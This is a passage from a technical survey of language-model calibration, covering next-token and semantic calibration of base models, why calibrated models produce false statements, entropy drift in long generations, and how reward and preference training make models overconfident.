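−ln p(t₁, …, tₙ) = −ln p(t₁) − ln p(t₂ | t₁) − … − ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

A base model is calibrated on the next token if, among all the places in real text where it gives some token a probability of 0.3, that token comes next 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Even a model that writes badly can meet this requirement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from only the two words before it. Such a model writes mostly gibberish, but with enough training text its probabilities can match how often each word follows those two, which makes it calibrated.

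### Early measurements

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, with smaller networks that had no such pretraining. They trained each model further on three language tasks and measured ECE with ten bins, both on similar data and on data from a different source. The table compares RoBERTa, which has 110 million parameters, with ESIM, which has 4 million:

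| Task | ESIM, similar data | RoBERTa, similar data | ESIM, different source | RoBERTa, different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.084 | 0.096 |
| Most plausible continuation | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.196 | 0.119 |

The larger, pretrained model was more accurate on every task and usually better calibrated, contrary to the trend Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. On similar data, temperatures between 1.1 and 1.4 brought RoBERTa's ECE below 0.01. This study is only indirect evidence of next-token calibration, although later papers cite it as evidence. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, and Desai and Durrett measured them only after further training on labelled examples.

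In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and measured the probability of each label as the next token. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including logic problems that were difficult for it. Across the tasks in one large collection, calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy.

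Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when five solved questions came before the new one. The answer format mattered too, because if the model has to write out its answer, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of a single answer, whereas with lettered options all of it goes to one letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Even the largest model gave this option too little probability, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. When Kadavath and colleagues asked it whether a proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

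OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a reliability diagram for the base version of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The model's confidence generally matched how often it was right. This is the best-known evidence that base models are calibrated, although it covers one model on part of one benchmark.

### Measurements on newer models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them. The paper still describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but it relies on earlier work for this claim.

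*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text generated by artificial grammars and found that their ECE on new text fell as pretraining went on. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were usually calibrated on short answers, although it grouped answers by meaning instead of looking at single tokens. The clearest evidence of poor calibration in open base models comes from long texts the models write themselves.

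### The single-pass explanation

As we saw, a network that trains on each example only once should be about as well calibrated on new data as on its training data. Developers usually train a base model on each text about once, and Błasiok and colleagues give this as a case where we can reasonably treat the training loss as the expected loss on new data.

This leads to an explanation in five steps, not all of which have proofs:

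| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The loss on each new text is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss | Proved, if the texts are independent random draws |
| A deep network can apply a simple correction to its own logits | Proved for networks with room for a few more layers |
| Training finds such a correction whenever it would lower the loss | Conjecture |
| If no such correction would lower the expected loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, including for many classes |
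| Calibration on the training text carries over to a particular set of questions | Plausible if the training text contains enough similar questions |

The third step is more plausible for single tokens than for longer answers, because the network already computes all the logits the correction uses, and its last layers could learn to adjust them. The theorem about unlucky network sizes only partly supports this step, because it assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also treats this step as an assumption.

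The last step matters because most calibration tests use exam questions, which make up very little of the training text. In the earlier example, correcting a probability of 0.7 to the true rate of 0.6 lowered the log loss by about 0.02. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiple-choice question, correcting only those answers would lower the average loss by about 0.00000002, too little to influence training much. Good calibration on exams therefore probably depends on corrections that also help with other kinds of text. This might be why models handled an unusual option such as "none of the above" so badly.

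Memorization is also unlikely to explain why the small models of Kadavath and colleagues were less calibrated than the large ones. All the models trained on 850 billion tokens, about 16 per parameter for the largest model and more than 1,000 for the smallest, so the smallest was least able to memorize its training data. Limited capacity or difficulty with the question format is a more likely cause.

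### Text that the model writes itself

All of this concerns predictions that follow real text. When a model generates text, it picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities and adds it to the text, so its later predictions follow its own words.

We can check calibration by comparing the model's log loss with its entropy. The log loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of real text, and the entropy is the average of −ln p over tokens sampled from the model. If the model's whole list of probabilities is calibrated, then wherever it outputs p₁, p₂, …, token k comes next with frequency pₖ. The average log loss in those places is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is also the entropy. The two averages should therefore agree as long as the preceding text is real.

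Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that log loss and entropy differ when a model has been continuing its own text for a long time. They reported both as perplexities, meaning e raised to the log loss or the entropy. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Model | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity from entropy of its own long texts |
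|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer trained on a billion-word corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

Small next-token errors can add up over a long text. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that predicts perfectly except for a small chance, at each word, of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the model's probabilities on real text are off by only about 0.001, so it is almost perfectly calibrated on the next token. But by the thousandth word, 63% of the texts it generates have switched to random words.

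They also proved that a correction with one parameter, α, removes the mismatch. It replaces the probability p of each whole text with a multiple of p^(1+α), with the multiple chosen so that the probabilities of all texts still add up to one. This is temperature scaling applied to whole texts instead of tokens. The value of α is chosen to minimize the log loss on real text. At that minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to α is zero, which means that ln p has the same average over the corrected model's texts as over real texts. The corrected model's entropy therefore equals its log loss. The correction cannot raise the loss, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and it lowers the loss if the two averages differed before.

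Training did not find such a correction partly because it may lower the loss only slightly. For GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.004 per token, from a loss of about 3.17. The correction is also very hard to compute, because it requires a sum over all possible texts, and there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. The single-pass explanation covers only corrections that a network can easily learn, so it doesn't predict that training would remove this drift.

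Braverman and colleagues therefore tested a correction that needs less computation. It also has one fitted number, and it accounts for how uncertain the model would be right after each candidate word. On an LSTM, an older type of network, it lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that newer models' entropy still rises well above their log loss as they generate longer text. They tested 19 open base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programs. In the newer of these families, a model ten times larger had only about 26% less calibration error on text, but 55% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on text.

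Cao and colleagues suggest that models derail after generating an item that occurred only once in training. If the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^a, the chance of generating such a one-time item scales as m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. They measured a at about 1 for the two kinds of text, so the chance hardly shrinks as m grows, and at 1.5 for code, where it shrinks as m^(−1/3). The measured trends roughly agree with this explanation, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

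Lowering the temperature at each token reduced the entropy but raised the log loss. Cao and colleagues proved that this trade-off can be avoided in principle by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow. They assume that another model can predict that entropy accurately, and they consider the procedure impractical.

### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

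In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make false statements even if its training text contains none. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of false ones. Let p be the distribution of real texts, all of them valid, and q the model's distribution. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts.

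Their measure of miscalibration is

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|,

the difference between how often the model writes a text in A and how often a real text is in A. To see how δ relates to the log loss, multiply the probability of every text in A by s and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The log loss changes by

−p(A) · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · q(A)).

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A), so δ is the absolute value of the slope. If the slope is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. A model that can represent this rescaling and is at a local minimum must therefore have δ = 0. This is a weak form of calibration, since it covers only one set of texts.

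The next step turns the model into a classifier that labels a text valid if it is in A and false otherwise. Let m be its error rate when half the cases are real texts and half are false texts picked at random. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof is short. The number 2m is the share of real texts outside A plus the share of false texts inside A. We bound each part separately:

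- Every false text inside A has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of false texts inside A is at most the probability that the model writes one of them.
- The share of real texts outside A is 1 − p(A), which is at most δ plus the probability that the model writes a text outside A. The valid texts outside A have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so they contribute at most |V|/|E|. The rest of that probability belongs to false texts.

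Adding the two parts gives the bound.

For example, suppose a model writes only statements about people's birthdays. Half of the people appear often in the training text, account for 80% of real statements, and have birthdays that the model has learned. The others account for the remaining 20%, and their birthdays never appeared in training. The model can only guess their birthdays, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The table compares a calibrated model with a cautious one that rarely mentions these people:

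| | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements about the unseen people | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| δ | 0 | 0.18 |
| Lower bound on the rate of false statements | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Actual rate of false statements | 0.199 | 0.020 |
| Extra log loss per statement | 0 | 0.30 |

The cautious model makes a tenth as many false statements, but its log loss is higher because it assigns too little probability to real statements about the unseen people. Pretraining would therefore favour the calibrated model.

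We can estimate the share of unseen facts from the training text alone. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is the share of statements whose fact occurs exactly once. This share, called the Good–Turing estimate, is therefore roughly the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact. Kalai and Vempala used it to show that a calibrated model makes false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate of roughly this share or higher. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

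Suppose 20% of the training statements are each about a person no other training statement mentions, and there are 364 wrong dates per person. The extended lower bound on a calibrated model's rate of false statements is then about 8% with a million training statements and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose rate in this example is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

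### Limits of the argument

The result does not make false statements inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes none, and neither does a program that answers only when it finds the answer in a correct database. Such systems avoid false statements by not predicting ordinary text, so they are not calibrated in the sense of the theorem.

Kalai and Vempala restrict their argument to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Mistakes in arithmetic and invented references to articles that the training text mentions many times need another explanation, such as limited capacity. The bound also depends on how probability is distributed over the facts. According to *Innovation* (2026), without an extra assumption about that distribution, the error term in the original bound grows with the size of the training corpus, making the bound uninformative for a large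 enough corpus.

Another objection is that the theorem uses calibration over whole statements, which does not follow from calibration on single tokens. To rescale the set A, a network would have to adjust its first tokens according to the probability of a text it has not finished writing. This is plausible for a birthday but less so for a long document, and the entropy drift shows that models leave some corrections to whole texts unlearned. However, the drift makes the model's own texts less probable than real ones, so q(A) is probably smaller than p(A). If so, the difference p(A) − q(A) raises the proof's lower bound on false statements.

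A calibrated model's probabilities at least show when it is guessing. In the birthday example, the model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date for a person it didn't see in training, and a probability close to 1 to a birthday it has learned. Software that reads these probabilities could flag the guesses, but a person reading only the text sees a definite date in both cases.

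## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

A model that writes out its answer, instead of choosing a letter, splits the answer's probability among different wordings. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Its confidence in Canberra is the total probability of all wordings with that meaning.

### Why calibrated tokens are not enough

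The probability of a single wording can be misleading. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) took multiple-choice science questions and replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase that the model scored highest. Accuracy rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. Part of this gain is artificial, because only the correct option had several chances to score well.

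Adding up the wordings solves this problem, but calibrated tokens can still add up to miscalibrated answers. Suppose that every answer opens with "It's" or "The answer is", equally often in the model's output and in real text, and that one of two possible answers follows. The table gives the probability of the answer the model favours, and how often real text continues with it, for three invented kinds of question:

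| Kind (share of questions) | After "It's": predicted, actual | After "The answer is": predicted, actual | Total confidence | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B (25%) | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C (25%) | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Half of the predictions of 0.9 come from kind A, where they are too high, and half from kind B, where they are too low. These errors cancel, as do those at 0.6. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on the next token, yet its confidence in the whole answer is wrong by 0.1 for every kind of question.

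### Measuring confidence in a meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, researchers at Apple measured confidence by sampling. They showed the model five solved examples and a new question, and drew 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Canberra, the semantic confidence is 0.7. Semantic calibration requires the largest group to match the correct answer on 70% of the questions with a confidence of 0.7.

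For most mathematics questions, a simple program extracted the final number or expression from each response and compared the results. For trivia, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each response to a short core answer and then checked whether two answers had the same meaning, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would be grouped together.

Sampling adds error. If an answer's true share is 0.7, its share among 50 sampled answers is typically off by about 0.065. Choosing the largest group also inflates the confidence when two groups have similar probabilities. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the larger group's share of 50 samples averages 0.556, so a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident on such questions.

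### The theorem for groups of answers

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. We could lower its loss by making every wording of its top answer less probable on those questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no reweighting of its top answer, chosen as a function of its confidence in that answer, would lower the log loss.

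To state it formally, let p(z | x) be the probability that the model answers question x with the text z. A grouping function B assigns each answer to one of finitely many groups. The probability of group k is

π(k | x) = sum of p(z | x) over all texts z in group k.

Let k\* be the group with the highest probability and c(x) = π(k\* | x) the model's confidence in it. A reweighting is a function τ that assigns each confidence a number between −1 and 1. It multiplies p(z | x) by e^τ(c(x)) for every text in the top group, leaves the other texts alone, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The theorem states that

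Pr[the correct answer is in k\* | c(x) = v] = v for every v

holds exactly when no τ lowers the expected log loss.

We can prove this by looking at the questions with one confidence c. Let a be the share of them on which the top group is right, and let t = τ(c). The reweighting changes the average log loss on these questions by

ln(1 + c·(e^t − 1)) − a·t.

This is a convex function of t, and its slope at t = 0 is c − a. If a = c, the minimum is at t = 0 and no reweighting helps. Otherwise, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the loss is lowest at t = −0.44, as in the earlier example with a single probability.

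The proof does not depend on what the groups mean. The theorem would still hold if we grouped answers by their first letter or their length, so it cannot by itself explain why models should be calibrated over meanings. To explain that, we also need to know which reweightings a network can learn.

### Making the correction one token at a time

A language model cannot change the probability of a whole answer directly. It has to adjust each token as it writes. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top group, given the question and the tokens so far, including the candidate for the next token. The reweighting multiplies the probability of that candidate by

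1 + (e^τ − 1)·g

and then rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one. The formula averages over all the ways the answer could continue. A share g of them end in the top group and get the factor e^τ, and the rest keep a factor of 1.

Here is the first step of lowering the confidence in Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6, treating each word as one token:

| First token | Probability | g | Factor | New probability |
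|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.257 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.476 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |

After "It's", the same formula lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.8 to 0.72. The total probability of the answer Canberra is then 0.257 + 0.476 · 0.72 = 0.6, as intended.

The arithmetic is simple, but it requires g for each candidate before the model has written anything. The factor for "It's" depends on how answers that open with "It's" usually end. The Apple researchers prove that if a network can already compute these probabilities, a small circuit of fixed depth can make the correction. They describe such a model as one that "knows" its own distribution of answers, meaning that it can compute how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't tell which one is correct.

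It seems easy for a model to predict its answer to a question about a capital city before it starts writing. For a long calculation, it usually cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

### Which links are proved

The full explanation extends the single-pass account of next-token calibration and keeps its main gap:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top group lowers the log loss | Proved, for any grouping |
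| A network that can compute g needs only a small addition to make the reweighting | Proved |
| If a small addition can represent a correction, training can learn it | Conjecture |
| Training makes every easily learned correction that would lower the loss | Conjecture, with partial support from the theorem about unlucky network sizes |
| What holds on the training text also holds on a particular set of questions | Assumption |

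The last link assumes that the model can recognize which kind of question it is answering. Otherwise, overconfidence on trivia could cancel underconfidence on mathematics, leaving the model calibrated on the mixture but on neither part. Recognizing clearly different kinds should be easy, but the assumption can fail for questions unlike the training text. The Apple researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned how often people repeat a false belief may repeat it with high confidence.

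The argument also does not extend to full calibration, where the corrections could depend on the entire list of group probabilities. There are far too many such corrections for training to learn.

### Base models that answer directly

The explanation implies that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly but may not be when they reason first. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this prediction in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The evaluations also included post-trained versions, which were often overconfident.

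Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains primary-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition math problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. On all four datasets, the models answered in a word or short phrase, or in a full sentence. On the math problems, they also answered after step-by-step reasoning.

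Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets. Calibration was about the same for full sentences as for short phrases, although the wording of full sentences varied much more. This supports the idea that wording matters little as long as the model can predict the meaning.

Model size made no clear difference to calibration, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Because developers often do not publish training details, the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated, perhaps because they handled the format better.

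The calibration errors are SmoothECE values computed with a smoothing width of 0.05, which the researchers fixed so that the values would resemble a binned ECE with bins of that width. They are therefore not directly comparable with SmoothECE values whose width is chosen automatically from the data.

The base models were consistently calibrated, unlike the image classifiers, some of which were badly overconfident. The Apple researchers attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training while the log loss gets worse.

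### Why step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident

The same base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, even though reasoning usually makes models more accurate.

The reason is that semantic accuracy counts only the most common answer. Suppose each attempt at a word problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the other attempts are spread over many wrong answers, none with a probability above 10%. About 30 of 50 attempts will give the right answer, and a wrong answer will rarely appear more than ten times. The most common answer is therefore almost always right, even though only about 60% of attempts give it. Base models showed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer had a weak plurality but was nearly always correct.

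For a confidence of 0.6 to be calibrated, the largest group would have to be wrong on 40% of such questions. This can happen when a model lacks a fact and keeps making the same wrong guess. Calculation errors, however, scatter over many answers, so the most common answer is still right.

The theorem implies that some reweighting would lower the loss. If the top answer is right 98% of the time, raising its share from 0.6 to 0.98 would lower the loss by 0.42 per solution, almost 19 times as much as correcting 0.7 to 0.6. This large reduction remains available because the network cannot easily make the correction. Before the first step, it would have to predict which answer most of its attempts will reach. At each later step, it would have to detect when a candidate token makes that answer less likely, which often means detecting a mistake before making it.

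The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they gave a number immediately, so mathematics itself was not the problem. Calibration failed in the setting where the final answer should be hardest to predict in advance, which is good evidence for the proposed explanation.

### Predicting calibration without correct answers

The Apple researchers also tested directly whether a model could predict its own answers. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. In each layer it modifies, the adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to the weights. The matrices had rank 8, so the adapter could make only limited changes.

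For each GSM8K training question, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the base model and kept only the final answers. They trained the adapter to produce these answers immediately, with the same frequencies. If the base model had reasoned step by step, the adapter had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. The targets were the base model's own answers, right or wrong, so the test didn't require knowing the correct ones.

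They then measured how well the adapter did on 2,000 new questions, using

gap = log loss of the adapter on the model's answers − entropy of the model's answers.

The entropy is the lowest log loss any predictor can reach, so a perfect adapter has a gap of zero. For example, if the model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the adapter predicts 0.5 for each, the log loss is 0.693, the entropy is 0.673, and the gap between them is 0.020.

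The researchers repeated this for five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles. Settings with a small gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all 15 points come from one model family and one dataset. Much of the correlation reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and reasoning could harm calibration for some other reason. The smallest model provides stronger evidence because it was miscalibrated even without reasoning, in the one direct style where the adapter predicted its answers poorly.

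### Later tests of agreement between answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result on reasoning. The study used 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, with mean response lengths ranging from 286 tokens on the simplest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. Agreement among ten sampled responses was well calibrated even after long reasoning, while stated confidence and measures based on token probabilities were not.

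However, this part of the study left out base models because they did not understand the long-form tasks well enough, so the finding that reasoning makes base models underconfident remains untested on those tasks. For the multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also asked about each option separately, so the only response groups were "correct" and "incorrect". One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model whose accuracy always exceeded its confidence by 0.2 would have a perfect correlation, so this figure alone would not reveal underconfidence, and their reliability diagrams are better evidence.

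Müller and colleagues list three ways agreement can mislead. A model may repeat the same mistake, a question may have several valid readings, or the grouping may merge different answers or split equivalent ones. Repeated mistakes are the most dangerous because they look exactly like certainty. Grouping errors are more likely with open-ended answers than with the numbers and fixed options in their study.

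Calibration also depends on the sampling temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that semantic confidence was poorly calibrated at commonly used fixed temperatures, such as 0.5. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, so a model calibrated at temperature 1 would become overconfident.

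Lamb and colleagues improved semantic calibration by choosing a single temperature to minimize log loss on held-out answers. This worked better than giving each token position its own temperature, which tended to overfit to filler words. The "base models" they describe as poorly calibrated are post-trained models without correction, so their result does not conflict with the Apple study.

### Sensitivity to wording

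Grouping answers by meaning doesn't account for the effect of the question's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that models can give very different answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and a paraphrase of it. They propose asking several paraphrases and pooling the answers, which made the uncertainty a better guide to which answers were right. They call this better calibration, but they measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether confidence matches how often the answers are right.

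A model can be sensitive to wording and still be calibrated. It might assign an answer a confidence of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, just as two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. But that difference may matter a great deal to someone with a single question.

The problem is more common in some tests than in others. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), paraphrases that kept all the information left the estimates within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one set of results and 100% in another. Changing the order of the information affected the estimates more. The tests used only 24 scenarios.

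Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that confidence should also be stable across equivalent answers and change when the meaning changes. In a simulation, they scored an artificial confidence estimate that depended only on the question's difficulty. Its ECE was 0.01, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. A group's share avoids this fault because all wordings in a group get the same confidence and different groups usually get different ones, but the share can still change when someone rephrases the question.

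*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, background and command of the language. A model calibrated on a benchmark in standard English could therefore be overconfident when answering people who write differently, and an average over the benchmark would not reveal this.

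## How post-training breaks calibration

A base model continues text, but most users want an assistant that answers them. Developers therefore train the model further, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict answers written by people or by other models. In preference training, it learns to produce the answers that people prefer. Many developers also reward the model for answers that a program has checked and found correct, such as the result of a calculation.

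Supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss, so the usual arguments for calibration apply to it. The other two stages have a different objective, and models that go through them are often overconfident.

### What reward training optimizes

Suppose a model is given many questions with two possible answers. The first answer is right for 70% of them, but the model cannot distinguish those questions from the rest. A calibrated model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7.

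Now reward each right answer with 1 and each wrong answer with 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability v, its average reward is

0.7 · v + 0.3 · (1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4 · v.

The average reward increases with v, so the best choice is v = 1. Answering with the calibrated probabilities gives an average reward of 0.58, while always giving the first answer gives 0.70. The average reward is one minus the expected absolute difference |y − v|, and the absolute difference, as we saw, is not a proper loss.

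*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of possible responses. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the responses' probabilities, so a model maximizes it by putting all its probability on one response with the highest reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues state that every optimal model does this, which is slightly too strong, because if several responses are right, any division of the probability among them earns the same expected reward.

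A model that puts all its probability on one answer stays calibrated if that answer is always right. But when the model can't work out the answer, its best strategy is still to give the most likely answer every time, which makes it overconfident. After such training, the model's probabilities reflect a choice of what to say and no longer estimate how likely that answer is to be true.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

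Developers often limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Let p be the base model's distribution over answers, q the new model's distribution, and r(y) the expected reward of answer y. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(q, p),

where y is drawn from q, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers. The best distribution is

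q\*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for p and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(q, q\*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*.

In the example, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, the same as the base model's probabilities. With β = 0.1, the two answers get weights of 0.7 · e⁷ ≈ 768 and 0.3 · e³ ≈ 6. The probability of the first answer therefore rises to about 99%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

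| Training | Probability of the first answer | Chance that the model's answer is right | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.61 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.63 |
| Reward, β = 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.678 | 0.91 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.46 |

A weaker penalty makes the model's answers more accurate and its probabilities worse. A simple correction could now lower the log loss from 1.46 back to 0.61, but training no longer minimizes log loss, so it doesn't push the model toward that correction.

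A single temperature can correct much of this miscalibration. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the first answer rise from 0.85 to 4.85, a factor of 5.7. If the base model's probability had been 0.6 or 0.9, the factor would have been 5.9 or 4.6, respectively. Dividing all three log-odds by a temperature of 5.7 gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86, close to the true rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

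This works only because the reward in the example follows the chance of being right. If raters also like a friendly tone, and this adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, the odds of that answer grow by another factor of e² ≈ 7.4, whether or not it is true. A single temperature can't correct this, because the distortion differs from answer to answer.

### Preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before this post-training but not after it.

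Kadavath and colleagues had already found this in 2022, in a model that RLHF had made more helpful and less harmful. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several unrelated tasks. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the token probabilities of Llama-70B, an open model.

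Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It does minimize a log loss, but for predicting which of two answers a person preferred, not which answer is right. If the model reaches the minimum, then for any two answers

new odds = base model's odds × (odds that people prefer the first answer)^(1/β).

Suppose the base model gives two answers the same probability and 70% of people prefer the first. With β = 1, the trained model would choose the first answer over the second 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the first would be (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

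Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this exaggeration "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

The most direct evidence comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which compared the semantic calibration of Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The DPO model differs from the supervised one only in the last training stage, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the DPO objective from that of the data used with it, and it covers only one model family.

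Across the study's larger collection, post-trained models were usually but not always overconfident. When they reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on the easy word problems of GSM8K and overconfident on harder competition problems. The underconfidence probably has the same cause as in base models.

The chat format may add to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

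Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the damage can be repaired. They tested models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from three collections, two general and one medical. They then tried temperature scaling and a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 other questions from the same collections. The results for the three DPO models were:

| Model | Accuracy after DPO | ECE after DPO | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with fine-tuning |
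|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 62% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
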